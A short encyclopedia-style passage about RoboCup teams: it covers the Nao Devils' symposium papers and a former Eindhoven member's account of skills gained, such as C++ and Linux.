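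Some teams also do publishable research. In 2025 the Nao Devils, from TU Dortmund University (2025), had five papers accepted at RoboCup's scientific symposium. In an interview in TU Eindhoven's *Develop yourself, have adventures, and do something useful*, a former member of the Eindhoven team mentions more ordinary benefits, such as learning C++, Linux, how to deal with the media, and how to add new functions to a complex system under time pressure.
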